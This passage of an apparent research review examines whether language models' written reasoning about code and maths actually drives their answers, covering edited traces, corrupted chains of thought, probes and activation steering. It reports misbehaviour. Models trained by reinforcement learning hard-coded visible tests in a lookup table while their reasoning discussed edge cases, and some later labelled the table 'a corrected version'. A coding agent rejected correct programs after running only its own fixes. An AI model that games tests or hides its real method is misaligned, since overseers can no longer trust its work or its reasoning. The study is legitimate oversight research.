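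It also matters whether a model corrects an error openly. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in worked solutions to maths problems and let the models continue. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, and as unfaithful if it reached the right answer without comment. Somov and colleagues' test can't make this distinction, because the inserted text ends at "Final Answer:" and a model can't point out the false value even if it has detected it. Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen-3's built-in reasoning, to treat all the models alike, so it couldn't reason about the conflict before answering. When Kang and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 cases they labelled by hand.

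The results with the stronger prompts are the best evidence against deliberate error correction. These prompts included an instruction to trust the trace over the code, which removes the reason for a helpful correction, and most models behaved much as before. However, a model that has to answer immediately may be unable to follow such an instruction. In CodeCrash, the instruction to ignore comments also helped mainly when the models could write out their steps. Running the stronger prompts with Qwen-3's reasoning switched on would be a fairer test.

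The edits could also be harder to detect. Somov and colleagues' example changes only the last variable, which leaves the correct `x = 3` directly above the false `y = 7`. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the false number had already been repeated. Changing `x` to 6 as well would make the trace agree with `y = x + 1`, and only the call `f(3)` would contradict it. A model that still answered 8 would have to be working from the call and the code.

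A model can also look back at the code without its trace being dishonest. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* cites the writer nostalgebraist's point that a strict path from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A programmer who traces a function on paper and then checks the result against the code has still given a true account of the work. The edits show that Qwen-3's answer doesn't always depend on the trace, but they don't show that the original trace was a post-hoc explanation.

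### When a model needs its written steps

If models ignore edits mainly because they don't need the trace, edits should have more effect on problems they can't solve without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to do long multiplication. The model was almost always right when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle at three digits by three and failed completely on larger numbers.

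When the researchers changed a carried digit in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59471, as the changed digit implies, instead of the correct 59451. It followed the edit even though the original numbers were still in view and contradicted it, just as the code does in CRUXEval. The exceptions were mostly easy steps. For example, when the model multiplied 7967 by 1, it copied the number and ignored the changed digit. This fits the idea that a model bypasses steps it doesn't need. However, the small model had also been trained on this exact format, which may have made it more likely to follow its own steps.

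Models trained to write execution traces behave in a similar way on long programs. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave the Code World Model programs that repeatedly reshuffle the values of five variables. The model writes each line of the program as it runs, followed by the new values. Sometimes it wrote a line that differed from the program's next line, and every later value was then wrong. The model kept working from what it had written, even though the program was still in the prompt. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model was right 90% of the time after 128 steps, while without this help its accuracy collapsed after 64. Correcting the trace therefore changed the model's answers.

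The Code World Model also benefits from writing traces for short functions. *CWM* (2025) reports that the version with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, got its best CRUXEval score, 87.3%, by writing the full trace and did worse when it predicted the return value in one step. Somov and colleagues give no comparable CRUXEval score for their models without a trace, so we don't know whether writing one helped. If it didn't, the models' insensitivity to edits would be unsurprising. If it did, the trace must have contributed to some answers, and the best traces to edit would be those for programs that a model gets right only with a trace.

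## Free-text reasoning removed, cut short or corrupted

Researchers can change and recalculate the values in an execution trace. But most explanations of code are ordinary prose, such as "the loop stops one element short", and nobody can calculate exactly which verdict should follow from an edited version. Researchers therefore use less precise tests, in which they remove the prose, cut it short or insert a mistake. A few studies examine the network's internals instead. Much of this work uses mathematics and exam questions, so its relevance to code is often indirect.

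### Verdicts with and without an explanation

Farrag's November 2026 experiment is the most direct test of removing free-text reasoning about code. It re-tested Jin and Chen's finding in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking for explanations makes models reject more correct programs. Six models each judged the same short Python and Java programs under three prompts, so each model's verdicts on the same program can be compared across prompts. One prompt asked only whether the program met its written requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the last asked for an explanation and a fix.

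Farrag first checked the labels that Jin and Chen had used. One set of tests defined its assertions but never ran them, so 252 faulty programs had passed. The 533 pairs of programs in that set also covered only 91 different tasks. After the audit, and with Java versions added, Farrag had 424 correct programs and 612 faulty ones. The table shows how many of the correct programs each model rejected:

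| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore made them more inclined to find fault, but it could not help them catch many more bugs because they already missed so few.

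In percentage points, the effect was much larger for Jin and Chen's five older models. By Farrag's averages, they rejected 41.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix, an increase of 18.8 points. Under the same scoring, Farrag's models rejected 14.9% and 20.3%, an increase of 5.4 points. In both studies, the longer request multiplied false rejections by about 1.4. Stronger models were less affected, with Claude Opus 5.5's rate rising by 1.9 points and Haiku 5.5's by 7.8.

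### What changed and unchanged verdicts prove

Of 2,537 paired verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection when the model also had to explain and fix the code, and 22 changed from rejection to acceptance. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the added request must have caused most of the 158.

The written explanation may not have caused the effect. Farrag used two rules to find the verdict in a response, one of which took the first YES or NO anywhere in the text. The rules agreed on 99.9% of answers, which suggests that the models usually gave the verdict before the explanation. In that case, the cause would be the request itself. Asking for a fix implies that something is broken, and Farrag suggests that models may accept that premise.

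The other 2,357 verdicts (93%) stayed the same whether or not the model had to write an explanation for the reader. This doesn't prove that the explanations were post-hoc. Five of the models ran at their default reasoning settings and Haiku ran at high effort, so they may have worked through the program in hidden reasoning before giving a bare verdict. The reasons a model writes down when asked may be the same ones it used when it gave only a verdict.

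A small effect is hard to interpret even when researchers block the chain of thought itself. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But preventing the answer from drawing on the chain of thought affected Qwen3-8B less than the other model, the opposite of what we would expect if this test measured the same kind of faithfulness.

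The proposed fixes in Farrag's experiment are more informative, because anyone can run them. The models rejected supposedly correct Python programs 195 times. In 39 cases, the fix for the reported fault did not change the program's output on any generated input. In another 57, the original and fixed programs gave different outputs on an input, and the written requirement supported the fixed version, so the model had apparently found a mistake in the benchmark.

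Farrag also tested a coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, that could execute code while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews and rejected the program in all of them, although it had successfully run the original program in only one. In 168 of these reviews, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix, so the runs did not test its objection to the original. The agent may have found the faults by reading, since it caught every faulty program in the set, but it also rejected 18% of the correct programs.

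### Corrupted steps on easy and hard questions

The edited traces in the previous section suggested that models ignore written steps they don't need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested a version of this idea on free-text reasoning about mathematics, exam questions and logic puzzles. None of its three datasets was a code benchmark.

They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. One solution contained the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the edited version said that she buys 7 and has 12. The model could then respond in three ways:

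- **Silent bypass:** it writes that she has 8 apples, without mentioning the 7.
- **Self-correction:** it points out that the problem says 3, not 7.
- **Error propagation:** it continues with 12 apples and gets the wrong answer.

Jia and Mu used seven kinds of edit. For mathematics, they changed a number or swapped an operator. For the other questions, they asserted a wrong answer confidently, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or contradicted a fact. The table shows how often the error propagated, with the model's accuracy on the unedited questions in brackets:

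| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU, exam questions | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mostly logic and language | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed corrupted steps more often on questions that were harder for them. DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, followed them much less often overall, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

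The datasets differed in both difficulty and the kind of edit, because only the school mathematics had edited numbers. The best evidence for an effect of difficulty therefore comes from within MMLU, where the format and the edits stayed the same. Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, an easy subject for it, to 53.7% in global facts.

Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. Text edits to school mathematics propagated 6.5% of the time, while number edits to harder arithmetic problems propagated 64.5% of the time. They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit, and attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty. However, text edits to the same hard arithmetic problems propagated only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than number edits. Evidently, a corrupted step has to affect the calculation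 the model is doing, and difficulty alone doesn't make the model follow it.

The automatic labels probably overstate the rates of error propagation for BIG-Bench Hard. Two people read a sample of the continuations, and in its randomly chosen part they found error propagation in 0% of school mathematics cases, 15% of exam questions and 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% for BIG-Bench Hard under the automatic labels. The rate still rises across the three groups, but less steeply. The study cannot show how often models correct errors openly, because the boundary between silent bypass and self-correction depended on the grader's instructions. Among continuations without error propagation, the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% under four versions of the instructions.

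If the pattern extends to code, a mistake planted in the reasoning should have little effect on the verdict for a three-line function and more for a long program that the model can barely trace without writing out the steps. As models became able to trace longer programs this way, a program would have to be longer before a planted mistake had much effect.

### Recovery and the wording of the reasoning

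The February 2026 experiments by von Recum and colleagues, which also contained no code, fit this account. Their nine reasoning models usually recovered from corrupted reasoning, but the researchers had kept only the 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. Three of the seven interventions planted a wrong step, a false fact or the start of an unrelated chain of thought, two inserted noise, and two were meant to be harmless. The researchers intervened at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations each time.

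Having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, and by more than most planted errors did. The paraphrase was meant to be a harmless edit that kept the meaning, and the researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check this.

They think this happened because paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains of thought expressed doubt, compared with 7% to 8% before and after the point where a paraphrase ended. Three of the models then wrote about 60% less reasoning, although two others wrote far more. Adding doubt, by contrast, helped with logic problems. After the researchers inserted an unrelated chain of thought near the start, the single word "Wait" raised the share that a model solved in most of its attempts by 20.5 points.

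The wording of a chain of thought can therefore affect the answer separately from the argument it makes. Someone reviewing the reasoning would probably check whether each step is true and follows from the last, and so would see nothing wrong with a confident paraphrase. But the "wait" missing from that paraphrase may be why the model failed to check a later step. Removing such phrases from a code review to make it easier to read could have the same effect if the model continues from the shortened version.

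Removal and corruption can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model's answers depend on its written reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports both tests on five small models, using yes-or-no questions unrelated to code. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models changed only 2% to 14% of their correct answers on this task. When they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78%. The models didn't need written reasoning to answer, but they often followed bad reasoning when it was there.

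### Reasoning steps inside the network

Tests on text can't show what happened before the model wrote it. As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to study judgements about code. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, 200 tasks about whether a piece of code had a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

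The researchers fed the model's own text back into it and recorded its activations. Probes then predicted from them whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high score is possible even if these steps didn't produce the verdict. Similarly, a program can calculate and store a value it never uses. A debugger will show the value, but deleting the line won't change the output. In the vulnerability experiment, the model had already read the text when the researchers recorded its activations, so after a phrase like "this is a buffer overflow", the activations would naturally contain traces of those words. A classifier that saw only the text did about as well as the probes, and the probes gained no more over it on the model's own analyses than on another model's.

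The experiment also provides less evidence about the chain of thought than the term "reasoning steps" suggests. For 170 of the 200 tasks, the software kept only what the model wrote after its reasoning had ended, so the probes mostly covered the final explanation.

To test for a causal role, Li and colleagues changed the activations while the model wrote new answers. They replaced the signal along the probe's direction for "identifies a vulnerability" with its average value. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 test cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The change along the probe's direction also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 answers that originally had one. Repeated runs without intervention produced identical text, so randomness can't explain these changes.

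This is weak evidence that the signal mattered. The difference in verdicts falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and the software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases. The random directions changed many answers too, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show selective control over the named step.

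Even a clear result would not show whether the written explanation affects the verdict, because the same internal signal could produce both the verdict and the sentence about a vulnerability. The sentence would then accurately describe something that influenced the verdict, but deleting it would not change the verdict. To show that the text itself had an effect, a researcher would have to change the text without changing the earlier activations.

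### Answers that precede the reasoning

*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* trained probes on activations from the last token of the prompt, before the chain of thought began, so the probes could not read the answer from the model's explanation. On most tasks, they predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9 on the same scale. They were almost perfect for anachronisms and questions about acceptable behaviour. Scores were only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task where writing out steps generally helped the models most.

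The model's answer may be predictable early only because the question is easy. For example, the word "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima makes the answer predictable even if the model hasn't settled on it. The researchers therefore pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it generated its response. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

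The resulting chains of thought show two forms that post-hoc reasoning can take. In one, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible now wrote that he was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In the other, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit but then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". The Messi response contains a made-up reason for the new answer, while the limes response contains a true premise that its answer contradicts, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded a 4 and then reported the planted 3.

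Such clear-cut cases were the minority. In a sample of 200 changed answers, a model grader found 47 with a false premise that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that didn't support it. Another 108 had both faults. These incoherent responses became more common under stronger steering, which the researchers link to a general loss of reasoning ability. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some answers may have changed because steering affected them directly rather than through an earlier commitment that shaped the reasoning.

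The researchers tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the effect did not carry over to it. Its answers were generally harder to predict before the reasoning began, and steering changed them no more than a random push did. They suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers while writing the chain of thought. A comparable test on code could use yes-or-no functions such as the sortedness check, with half the inputs returning False. If a probe could predict the answer before any tracing, and did so equally well for short and long lists, that would suggest the model was using a shortcut.

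### A repair that hard-codes the tests

The clearest mismatch between reasoning and answer in a code task comes from program repair, where the model writes a new program instead of giving a verdict. Jia and colleagues trained two Gemma 3 models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each prompt contained a buggy program and several visible tests, and the model earned a reward by passing the tests. It could pass by fixing the bug or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test input.

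One program should check whether a small grid of characters appears inside a larger one. The buggy version reads the wrong rows and loops over the wrong range. After ordinary training, the model's chain of thought complained repeatedly that the program didn't handle an empty list or other edge cases. It proposed sliding a window across the grid and adding error handling. The program it then submitted did nothing of the kind:

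```python
if lines == CASE_1:
    return 'Yes'
if lines == CASE_2:
    return 'No'
```

It continued in this way for all eight visible tests, although the prompt had said not to hard-code them. It passed those tests and failed the hidden ones. The reasoning did not mention the lookup table.

Jia and colleagues describe what is missing with three conditions. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer.

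- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

The repair fails the first two. A reader who saw only the reasoning about edge cases would not predict a lookup table. The table's contents came from tests in the prompt that the reasoning never mentioned. Testing necessity requires a separate experiment, because the printed reasoning can't show what would have happened if it had been different.

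The researchers then changed how the models learned from their rewards. In one method, only the chain of thought could contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. In another, the answer could not draw directly on the prompt while the software calculated those changes. Both methods made the lookup table appear in the reasoning much more often, and the first did so most consistently. A related method that only blocked part of the learning signal between prompt and answer failed.

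The training reduced silent hard-coding but didn't stop the models from hard-coding. Under every method, the smaller model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The larger model showed the same pattern.

The disclosure was also limited. The main measure counted a lookup table as disclosed if its code appeared in the chain of thought, so a model could pass by drafting its answer there. In the printed example, all three models trained with successful methods wrote out the table in their reasoning, but each introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader would have to check the code to notice that the model had hard-coded the answers instead of fixing the bug.
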